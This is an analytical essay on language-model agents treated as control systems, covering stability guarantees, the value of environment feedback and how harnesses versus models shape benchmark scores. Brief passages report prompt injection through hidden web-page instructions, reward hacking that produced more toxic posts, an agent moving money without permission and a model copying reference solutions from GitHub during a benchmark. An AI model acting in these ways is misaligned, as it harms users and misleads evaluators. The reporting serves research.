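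Eslami and Yu also offer a practical rule for preventing hasty switches. The agent computes a score, switches to one controller when the score rises above h and switches back only when it falls below −h. If the score can't change faster than M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. Many thermostats use a similar gap between thresholds. The rule is harder to apply to a language model's judgement, which can flip when one sentence in the context changes, so M has no obvious value.

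The simulations used simple formulas for adapting and switching, and included no language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounds such as L may be hard to verify for language models. They include a term in their equations for the ambiguity of natural-language instructions, but set it to zero and leave it for later work.

### Language models as slow supervisors

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) surveys how engineers use language models in networks, vehicles, robots and groups of machines. Typically, the model adjusts a target, a limit or a setting every few seconds or minutes, while an ordinary controller with a stability proof runs the fast loop.

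This arrangement lets engineers reuse tools they already have. They can treat the model's response time as a delay, and a failed call as a lost data packet, after which the old setting stays in force. Numbers written in tokens can take only certain values, as with any digital signal. Du and Chan treat a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance, and assume that the ordinary controller can absorb disturbances up to a certain size.

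The heated room shows how that works. Suppose a language model chooses the target temperature r, and the old rule u = 1 + 0.5 × (r − T) sets the heater. At 0 degrees outside, the room follows

T(next) = 0.4 × T + 1 + 0.5 × r

If the model's target is never more than 2 degrees off, the room eventually stays within about 1.7 degrees of where it would otherwise be, no matter how often or when the model changes the target. But if the model writes 200 instead of 20, the room heads toward 168 degrees, or the highest temperature the heater can reach. A filter that rejects any target outside the range from 15 to 25 limits the deviation to about 4.2 degrees. This guarantee comes from the filter and the rule, so it requires no knowledge of the model.

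Du and Chan's general version is that if the ordinary loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the combined system should stay within a range that grows with the size of those errors. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions have to be established separately for each application.

Du and Chan also find that the guarantees get weaker as the model controls actions more directly. In LLM4PLC, a model writes code for industrial controllers, and engineers can verify the code before anyone uses it. In SayCan, a model proposes steps for a robot, and a second component filters out steps the robot can't carry out. In RT-2, the model outputs the robot's movements directly, with essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan put agents that reason, act and call tools by themselves in the weakest group too.

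The main gap reported between control theory and language-model agents is the lack of any reliable bound on the model's errors. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its output probabilities don't measure its error rate. Methods for verifying small neural networks don't scale to language models. Some planners use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that can guarantee a chosen rate of correct answers if new cases resemble those used for calibration, and request help when uncertainty is too high. This is probably the most promising approach, but a guarantee about each call weakens over a long run. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a run of 300 calls has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

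### What a proof of stability would need

A proof that an agent will finish its task could look like the stability condition by Zhang and colleagues, with one addition:

E[V(s(t+1)) | s(t)] ≤ V(s(t)) − ε, as long as the agent hasn't reached the goal

Here ε is a fixed positive amount, and V is never negative. The expected number of steps is then at most V(s(0)) / ε, by an established theorem about random processes that applies equally to language-model agents. If V is the number of failing tests, starts at 12 and falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, the agent needs at most 24 steps on average.

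Its premises are hard to satisfy. The state has to include the environment and everything in the harness that affects what happens next. Someone has to define V without referring to the agent's own chances of success, and V should reach zero only when the user has what they wanted, which passing tests don't ensure. Someone has to know how actions change the environment, how late the observations can be and how far the model or harness may change during the run. The inequality must hold in every state the run can reach, including contexts nobody has tried. That would take the kind of bound on a model's errors that Du and Chan found missing, and a good benchmark average doesn't provide one.

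Some properties are much easier to prove because they don't depend on the model. If the harness stops every run after 50 steps and each step has a time limit, every run ends. If the harness blocks changes to the test files, and the agent has no other way to reach them, no run changes the tests. Engineers similarly use safety filters to keep machines out of dangerous states, whatever commands the controller issues. We can't prove from such limits that the agent will get the library's due dates right, and for now people find that out by running it.

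## What does feedback from the environment add?

Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time. If it never looks at its results, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose it notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

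and all 20 succeed about 79% of the time. The model is no better at any single attempt than before.

### What the calculation leaves out

The second figure depends on several assumptions. Errors are independent, the agent can undo a wrong step, a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, and the agent never mistakes a correct step for an error. Here is what happens when some of them change:

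| Arrangement | Success per step | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 95.0% | 36% |
| Notices 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Notices 80%, but can't undo half of its errors | 96.9% | 53% |
| Notices 80%, but a retry works only 20% of the time | 95.8% | 42% |
| Notices 80%, but also redoes 10% of its correct steps | 98.3% | 71% |
| Notices every error, one retry | 99.8% | 95% |

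The fourth row is probably the most realistic for some faults. A model that gets a step wrong because it has misunderstood the task is likely to get it wrong again.

A short formula covers false alarms. Let p be the chance of getting a step right, d the share of errors that the agent notices, and f the share of correct steps that it wrongly redoes. If every redone step has the same chance p, the success rate per step is

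p × (1 + (1 − p) × (d − f))

The check helps only if d is greater than f. An agent that redoes 30% of its steps at random has d = f = 0.3, so it does more work and stays at 95%.

The figure of 36% also assumes that each step's chance of success is independent of the others. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time in nine out of ten tasks and 59% of the time in the rest. The average is still 95%, but about 74% of tasks finish without an error, even without feedback. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore make long tasks look much harder than they are.

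Agents can recover from many errors. *Prefix Executability* (2026) reports 200 runs of Meta's Llama-4 Maverick on tool-calling tasks from the BFCL-v3 benchmark. Only 10 runs had no failed step, but 138 of the other 190 still reached their goal, for an overall success rate of 74%. In one example, a tool rejected the agent's attempt to remove a contact, so the agent looked up the identifier it needed and tried again. Rejected calls are among the easiest errors to recover from, because the tool reports them and nothing in the environment has changed.

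Avoiding errors and recovering from them are also different abilities. Dual-Loop, a second design in the same experiment, had failed steps in only 25 runs with this model, but it recovered in none of those runs.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with reasoning alone, in which PaLM-540B wrote out its reasoning and an answer without looking anything up. Reasoning alone scored slightly higher on the HotpotQA questions, 29.4% against 27.4%, while ReAct did better at checking facts in Fever, 60.9% against 56.3%. In a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came from faulty reasoning more often than those of reasoning alone did, and almost a quarter came from searches that returned nothing useful.

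The gain was clearer on robots, which often drop things. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), Huang, Xia and colleagues compared their system with SayCan on a robot in a kitchen. SayCan's language model received no information about whether its last step had worked. The new system gave the model short text reports on whether a step had succeeded and which objects were in view. Over 120 trials, some with a person deliberately interfering, the success rate rose from about 31% to 60%.

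SWE-bench is a set of real faults in public code projects. Researchers first tested models on it by giving them some retrieved files and asking for a repair in one attempt. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks this way. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the same model could search the project, open files, edit them and run code, and it solved 12.5%. The agent could also choose which files to read and make many more calls to the model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from seeing the results of its edits.

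### Taking away only the results

Isolating the effect of tool results requires keeping the tools and withholding what they return. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Run, Read Back, Refine* with an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software, using 449 tasks and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent could search the documentation and run its script in every condition, and only what it got back from running the script varied.

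| What came back | Tasks passed | Tool calls per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 | 274 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 43.2 | 682 |
| Full output, with error messages | 76.5% | 25.6 | 550 |

Averaged over five runs, the full output added 7.7 percentage points. A bare "fail" added less and cost more, presumably because the agent had to guess what was wrong.

Liu and colleagues give more prominence to a larger figure, the 56.8-point gap between the full system and the same model without any tools, which passed 19.7%. Feedback from running scripts accounts for only part of that gap. An agent that could read the documentation but couldn't run anything passed 68.6%, almost the same as the agent that ran scripts but saw no output. An agent that could run scripts and see the output, but had no documentation, passed 66.2%.

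Seeing the results of running a script added about 46 points for a model without documentation and about 8 for a model with it. Documentation and feedback partly replace each other. If a manual lists a command's arguments, the agent doesn't need an error message to learn them.

A manual can't contain the present state of the environment, such as which part of a circuit is currently selected. Liu and colleagues usefully distinguish such facts from everything a model could have learned beforehand. They also propose a mathematical bound, which can't be right as printed. They define a "grounding gap" as the distance between what one would believe after observing the environment and what the model believed before, and they assume this gap shrinks to zero as observations become more accurate. But accurate observations are the most likely to change a mistaken belief, so the gap would often grow.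 The measurements don't depend on the bound, though outsiders will find them hard to repeat because the tasks come from vendors' private documentation.

Feedback can help even if nothing in the environment changes by itself. In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) had three models plan how a robot arm should sort objects in four kinds of task. Objects stayed where they were unless the robot moved them. The study compared a planner that kept to its original plan with one that started from the same plan but could write a new one if an action failed.

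With replanning, all the objects ended up in place more often in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 21.7% on average. Seven of the differences were statistically significant. With only 50 trials per combination, the result is about as clear as one could expect. The disturbances here were the models' own mistakes, such as placing one object where it would hit another.

But replanning didn't improve the logic of the plans, such as whether the right fruit went on the plate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the planner having only one chance to replan. The lack of feedback may matter just as much, since the software reports collisions but not a lemon in the wrong place. In the formula, d was high for collisions and close to zero for logical errors.

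### Fixed plans against replanning

A planner can also replan at fixed intervals instead of waiting for something to fail. Wang and colleagues had the robot's planner do so every two actions, and each new plan could correct a mistake or introduce one. This approach completed the most tasks in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those leads were significant.

*CheeseBench* (2026), which gives language models tests designed for laboratory rodents, hints at the same trade-off. A small Qwen model scored 28.9% when it chose one action per call, 51.9% with four, 45.9% with eight and 20.0% with sixteen. With only 15 trials per test at each setting, these results can't reliably identify the best number of actions, but sixteen without a new observation is plausibly too many.

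For larger models and more practical tasks, the best evidence is mixed. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared several ways of planning with three models. In one, the model wrote a complete plan, and the software carried it out without changing it. In another, the model looked at the result of each step and revised the rest of the plan if necessary. The table gives the success rate with revision minus the rate with the fixed plan, in percentage points:

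| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household text game) | +7.7 | +11.2 | +3.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | +2.3 | −6.4 | −7.7 |
| WebArena (websites) | +1.7 | −4.9 | +7.4 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | +0.5 | −0.4 | −3.3 |

Revision did better in seven of the twelve cases. The household game was the only setting where it helped every model, because a model there can't work out in advance where things are. To heat a tomato, for example, it first has to find the tomato, which may be in the fridge or on the countertop.

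The minus signs are harder to explain. In software repair, even the fixed plans solved between 25% and 37% of the tasks, which would be remarkable without reading any of the files. The plan's steps are probably general enough ("find the faulty function") that carrying them out involves reading results. If so, both versions have some feedback, and the experiment compares revising the plan with keeping it.

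How the agent uses feedback also matters, since more feedback doesn't make up for losing track of what to do. Oota and colleagues also ran a plain ReAct loop, which chose each action from the latest observations and had no written plan. It did worse than the fixed plan in seven of the twelve cases. With Gemma in the household game, the loop succeeded in 11% of tasks and the fixed plan in 52%.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) suggest that fixed plans had a poor reputation partly because, in earlier comparisons, they often had no way to recover from failure. They therefore let the model write a full plan and replan only if a step failed. They tested this with four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. They found no statistical evidence that choosing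 one step at a time was more accurate, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

This is less surprising because a step in their plans can use the result of an earlier one. To answer whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, the plan looks up the parent company in one step, and a later step refers to "the output of" that step by number. The software fills in the name when it arrives. A result from the environment thus changes a later action without passing through the model, which has to step in only when a lookup returns nothing valid. A lookup that returned the wrong company would not trigger replanning. Otani and colleagues accept that working step by step may still be better for exploratory or rapidly changing tasks.

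Exploring an environment first can also improve a plan in ways that reading the plan doesn't reveal. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals after one round of exploring a website and replanning, although the share of plan steps that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. Oota and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation, at least in the household game, between a judging model's rating of a plan and whether the plan worked.

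The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore favours some way of reacting to failure over none, but it doesn't show that an agent should reconsider after every step. Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models. Stronger models may predict more of what will happen, which would favour fixed plans, or make better use of results, which would favour replanning. I don't think anyone can tell from these numbers which effect is larger.

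### Information or just more attempts?

A loop gives a model new information, but also more attempts and more room to reason. One way to separate these effects is to let the model try again without new information.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer school mathematics problems, look for mistakes in their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, while GPT-3.5's fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-3.5's score rose to 84.3% when a program compared its answers with the correct ones and stopped it from revising those that were right. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had used this kind of help, which is unavailable when the answer is unknown.

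GPT-4's high starting score can explain its decline. At 95.5%, it had about 21 correct answers for every wrong one, so a review that repaired every wrong answer but spoiled one in twenty correct ones would still lower the score. Spoiling a correct answer does more harm than a false alarm in the earlier formula, where the step was redone from scratch with a 95% chance of success.

Later work got better results by training models to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a second attempt at competition mathematics initially lowered a Gemini model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct final answers and began to re-examine its own steps within a single long answer. Its score on a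 difficult mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

So the title of the 2023 paper no longer holds for reasoning models on problems like these. These models can improve an answer without outside information while answering. But their training did use outside information, because a program checked their answers and rewarded the right ones, which changed the models' weights.

Telling a model that its attempt at a reasoning problem failed may add little. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) had two small models attempt such problems repeatedly. Each model's context included its last response and a note that the response had failed. Removing the note lowered Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by only 0.46 percentage points, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by more.

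Feedback can give a model facts about its environment. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote code for a control policy. When the model had no results from running the code, the policy's return, the total reward it collected, collapsed. When the model received an analysis of the results, the return stayed above 839 through four revisions. Giving it the raw table of everything that had happened also led to high returns, but the return dropped to 415 along the way, and the table took four times as many input tokens. The drop may be due to chance, since this was a single series of revisions.

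### When feedback does harm

The formula already covers one way a loop can do harm. If the agent redoes correct steps more often than wrong ones, f is greater than d and the check lowers its success rate. Suppose a test for the library's lending program wrongly expects a book lent on 31 January to be due on 3 March. An agent that got the date right would see the test fail and change the program until it was wrong, whereas it would have left the program alone if it had never run the test.

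Sometimes another person supplies the misleading observation on purpose. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that instructions hidden in a web page could take over a chatbot that read the page. A model is exposed to such instructions only if it reads them, but any channel that returns useful results can also carry them.

Accurate feedback can also do harm if it measures the wrong thing. In experiments on reward hacking, Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model write posts for a simulated Twitter to increase engagement. When the model's context included its earlier posts and how much engagement they had received, it wrote posts that were more engaging but also more toxic. They describe a similar problem with an agent that pays bills. When a payment fails because the account has too little money, the agent may move money from another account without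 permission. The error message is accurate, but a program without the loop would have stopped at the failed payment.

In both cases, the loop returned information about the task but not about the side effects. A thermostat next to an oven fails in a similar way, because it responds to the heat around it and leaves the rest of the house cold. A more capable controller isn't necessarily safer, because it may find more ways to raise the number it receives.

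Errors can also harm later steps simply by staying in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this using long tasks in which each step was easy. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes, and larger models had the same problem. Models trained to reason before answering did not. The calculation about 20 steps assumed that errors are independent. For the models that did have the problem, this assumption is false, which suggests that whether it holds depends on a model's training.

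Deleting the history doesn't always help. In the robot experiments by Wang and colleagues, planners that received their previous plan and a report on each action completed more tasks in 21 of 24 comparisons, and some planners failed almost completely without this information. But in 16 of the 24, having the old plan also made them less likely to correct its logical mistakes. In *CheeseBench*, by contrast, a model did better with less history, scoring 57.0% with one step and 26.7% with ten, though again in very few trials.

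### When a loop is worth having

Together, these results suggest that a loop is most useful when the agent lacks a fact that only the environment can supply, and when the feedback depends on whether the last action was right. A detailed error message meets the second condition better than a bare "fail", and a test that checks the wrong thing may not meet it at all. The agent also needs enough skill to act differently next time, and the goal it is correcting toward has to be close to what people want.

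Feedback helps an agent correct an error only if it arrives while the error is still reversible. An agent that repairs a program can restore the old files and try again. If it sends the wrong due date to 5,000 library members, even a prompt and accurate complaint comes too late to stop the other messages. For actions like that, the agent needs feedback earlier, for example from sending the message to one test address first.

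## How much of an agent's performance comes from the model?

The experiments on feedback mostly kept the model fixed and changed the feedback it received. Agent leaderboards are usually less careful, listing one score beside a model's name even though the model and a harness produced it together. Zhang and colleagues object to this practice in the paper that treats the harness as a controller. They claim that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often affects scores more than the model does. They ran an experiment to test this claim.

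### Three models in three harnesses

GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 each attempted the same 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness, with up to 50 steps per task.

The minimal harness puts all earlier steps into the context in order and returns error messages unedited. The improved harness summarises older steps and retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools, retries failed calls and rejects an empty repair. The full harness also checks the work after every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

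The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

| | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved harness | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full harness | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's mean is (52.5 + 56.5 + 65.5) / 3 = 58.17, so its scores lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it. The variance is

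(5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²) / 3 = (32.1 + 2.8 + 53.8) / 3 = 29.6

which matches the table apart from rounding. The variances across harnesses average 18.48 and the variances across models average 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the others. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart.

The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and in six of the nine comparisons, switching harnesses changed which model did better. GPT-5.4 did best in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one.

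### What the ratio depends on

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because a public leaderboard gave them similar coding scores: 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This choice fits their claim, which covers only models of similar strength. But choosing models with similar scores also tends to make the variance across models small, and they divide by that variance.

If a weaker model had replaced GLM-5.1 and scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harnesses would help as much as before, and the average variance across harnesses would still be 18.48. But the average variance across models would rise to about 90.5, so the ratio of harness variance to model variance would fall from 7.8 to 0.2.

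The harnesses, however, were deliberately very different. Leaving out the minimal one reduces the ratio to about 3.3. But even the minimal harness, which the paper calls open-loop, returns results to the model, so the experiment can't show what an agent would score without feedback.

The comparison also cannot show which part of a harness helped. The improved harness differs from the minimal one in its context, tools, error messages, retries and handling of badly formatted output, among other things. From the logs, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improved harness's gains mainly to fewer malformed outputs, less repeated exploration and smaller edits. They attribute the full harness's further gains mainly to its checks, which caught repairs that fixed one test and broke others. These explanations are plausible, but nobody switched the features on one at a time to test them.

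Chance also affects the scores. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 58%, the standard error of a score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 4.9 points. The error in the difference between two scores is often smaller than it would be with separate sets of tasks, because every model and harness ran on the same ones. A different 100 tasks could still easily reverse gaps of 2 or 3 points between models, but would be less likely to reverse the gains from the full harness, which all three models showed.

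The repeated runs don't settle this because both used the same 100 tasks. They gave ratios of 8.7 and 6.8, and no score changed by more than one task.

The six reversals are also less impressive than they sound. With three harnesses, each pair of models can produce either no reversals or two, so six is the maximum for three pairs. Reaching it only requires that, for each pair, one harness rank the models differently from the other two. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one task in 200 attempts. If GPT-5.4 had solved one more task in that harness, two of the six reversals would have disappeared.

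The experiment is good evidence that, for these three models and tasks like these, replacing a basic harness with an elaborate one changed performance more than replacing one model with another. It doesn't follow that the harness supplied most of the performance. Suppose an agent succeeds only if the model writes a correct edit, which happens 60% of the time, and the harness delivers it without a fault, which happens 90% of the time. The agent then succeeds 54% of the time, and it never succeeds if either part is missing. Variance measures how much the available models or harnesses differ, and doesn't divide the 54% between the model and the harness.

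### Other comparisons of harnesses

Many earlier comparisons also found large differences between harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, totalling 21,730 attempts. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for software repair beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, the specialised harness did better in 9 of 12. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

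Zhang and colleagues quote results from this leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The leaderboard's own table for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* confirms the 46%. Both models scored 34 points higher in the specialised harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-5 in each harness.

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most combinations, and with 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points, but software faults might explain some of it. On three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. A harness that crashes lowers the score, but fixing the crash isn't the same as finding a better way to run an agent.

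Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from December 2025, reports that changing the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Zhang and colleagues also cite its remark that the harness has "the single biggest impact on the overall performance". Epoch AI was comparing the harness with other choices in setting up a benchmark, such as prompts and scoring methods, rather than with models. Later in the article, Epoch AI calls the company that hosts a model the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

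Differences between harnesses can be just as large outside software repair. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. The two richer harnesses helped mainly with tasks that took many steps.

Some effects that look large come from very few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks was 0.267 lower with a ReAct harness than with plain tool calls. Each task counted for 1/15 of the score, so the difference was four tasks.

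Changing the harness seems to affect the ranking of models more on some benchmarks than on others. On Online Mind2Web, where agents use websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the models' rankings are across harnesses, and reports 0.15 for Online Mind2Web and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.577.

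Larger studies disagree in the same way. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed between harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Ndzomga's study of 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which rankings stayed stable but scores became harder to predict.

### When the model matters more

The best evidence on the other side has the same design as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three newer models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode also have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The percentages of tasks solved were:

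| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The same calculation gives an average variance of about 3.7 across harnesses and about 16.8 across models. The ratio is 0.22, compared with 7.8 in the earlier experiment.

Another way to compare the experiments is to split the total variance among the nine scores into three parts. One part comes from the models' averages, one from the harnesses' averages and one from their interaction, meaning that some models gain more than others from the same change of harness. The totals are almost equal, at 19.0 for the experiment on SWE-bench Verified and 18.4 for the one on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but they divide very differently:

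| Source of variance | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Harness | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |

The experiments can differ this much because they compared different models and harnesses. Inkling was well behind the other two models, which made the variance across models large. Without Inkling, the average variances are both tiny, about 0.4 for harnesses and 0.5 for models. All three harnesses were also competent, and none resembled a deliberately weak baseline.

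This shows that the harness doesn't always have a strong effect, even when two models are close. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose claim excludes models that are clearly weaker than the rest. But scores around 96% leave little room for any harness to improve them. Dan and colleagues also made only one counted attempt at each task. At the level of single attempts, the task accounts for 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model for only 2.65% and the harness for 0.29%. Most of the rest is variation from one attempt to another.

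Scores have more room to differ on a subset of 51 hard tasks. Inkling solved 21 of them in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness. This fits Epoch AI's view that harnesses matter most for weaker models. The choice of model also made a large difference within one harness, mini-SWE-agent, where Kimi K3 solved 45 of the hard tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 27, though they ran at different effort settings.

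The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, did well. It beat Pi by 5.8 points with Inkling and was within about 1.5 points of both richer harnesses with the other models. Zhang and colleagues also cite a report by the software company Vercel that cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its results from 80% to 100%. These are still effects of the harness, but they are evidence against the idea that more software around the model makes a better agent.

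Equally accurate harnesses can also differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. For all three models, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, after adjusting for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. Agents that are already close to a solution may be more likely to test it, so testing may not have caused the whole difference.

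Some apparent effects of a harness come from what it lets the agent access. When Dan and colleagues checked the original SWE-Bench Pro, they found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it had solved. It still solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the original version as evidence that the harness affects performance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain may be real, but a fair comparison would give both harnesses the same internet access.

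### The same games with a different memory

The gap is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported that the same model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

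The Standard harness is the same for models from all companies, and the model chooses notes to carry from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
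| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the adapter also scored higher at the same setting, by 36 points at max and 45 at high. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, whose lowest score was 34 points above the Standard harness's best. The runs at max cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

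In both harnesses, the model acts and then receives the new state of the game, so both form a feedback loop with the environment. They differ in how much of the model's earlier thinking they also return to it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem two months earlier, with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

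OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable. It trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that treats every company's models alike, and expects a future general intelligence to manage with it. It now publishes both kinds of score, labeled separately, because they measure different things.

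Adding more components to an agent doesn't always help in these games either. In a contest that ARC Prize (2026) held on ARC-AGI-3, one winning entry had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

Newer models also scored much higher in the same harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW points out this error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits having made it too.

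That headline gives the harness too much credit. The score rose 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. Switching to the new model within the Standard harness added 55 points, and changing the harness and effort setting added the other 37. Changing the harness first could give a different split. But Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, on public games where it already scored higher than on the hidden ones, so the harness alone can't explain a score near 100%.

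Astra's result is also evidence that strong models can depend on their harness. Its score fell sharply when a harness withheld the model's earlier reasoning, which it needed for the task. The differences in the experiment by Dan and colleagues may have been small because all three harnesses supplied what strong models needed for software repair.

### Designs that separate the two

In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same harness. SWE-bench has a leaderboard that uses this design, with every model running in mini-SWE-agent and given only a command line. The results can show which model does best in that harness, and by how much, but not whether the order would be the same in another harness. In the first experiment, any of the three models would have come first if the right harness had been chosen for all of them.

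Testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee a meaningful ranking. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also used mini-SWE-agent, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 500 between first and third place.

The reverse design keeps the model fixed and changes the harness, as *SpatialBench* did with Claude Opus 4.5. This measures how the change affects that model's performance, but another model might improve less or even do worse.

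A factorial design tests every chosen model in every chosen harness, so it can also measure the interaction, which is how much the harness's effect depends on the model. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. In the table by Zhang and colleagues, going from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for GPT-5.4, so the interaction is 4.5 points. Researchers need repeated runs to tell such a difference from ordinary variation between runs, and enough different tasks to tell whether it would hold on other tasks.

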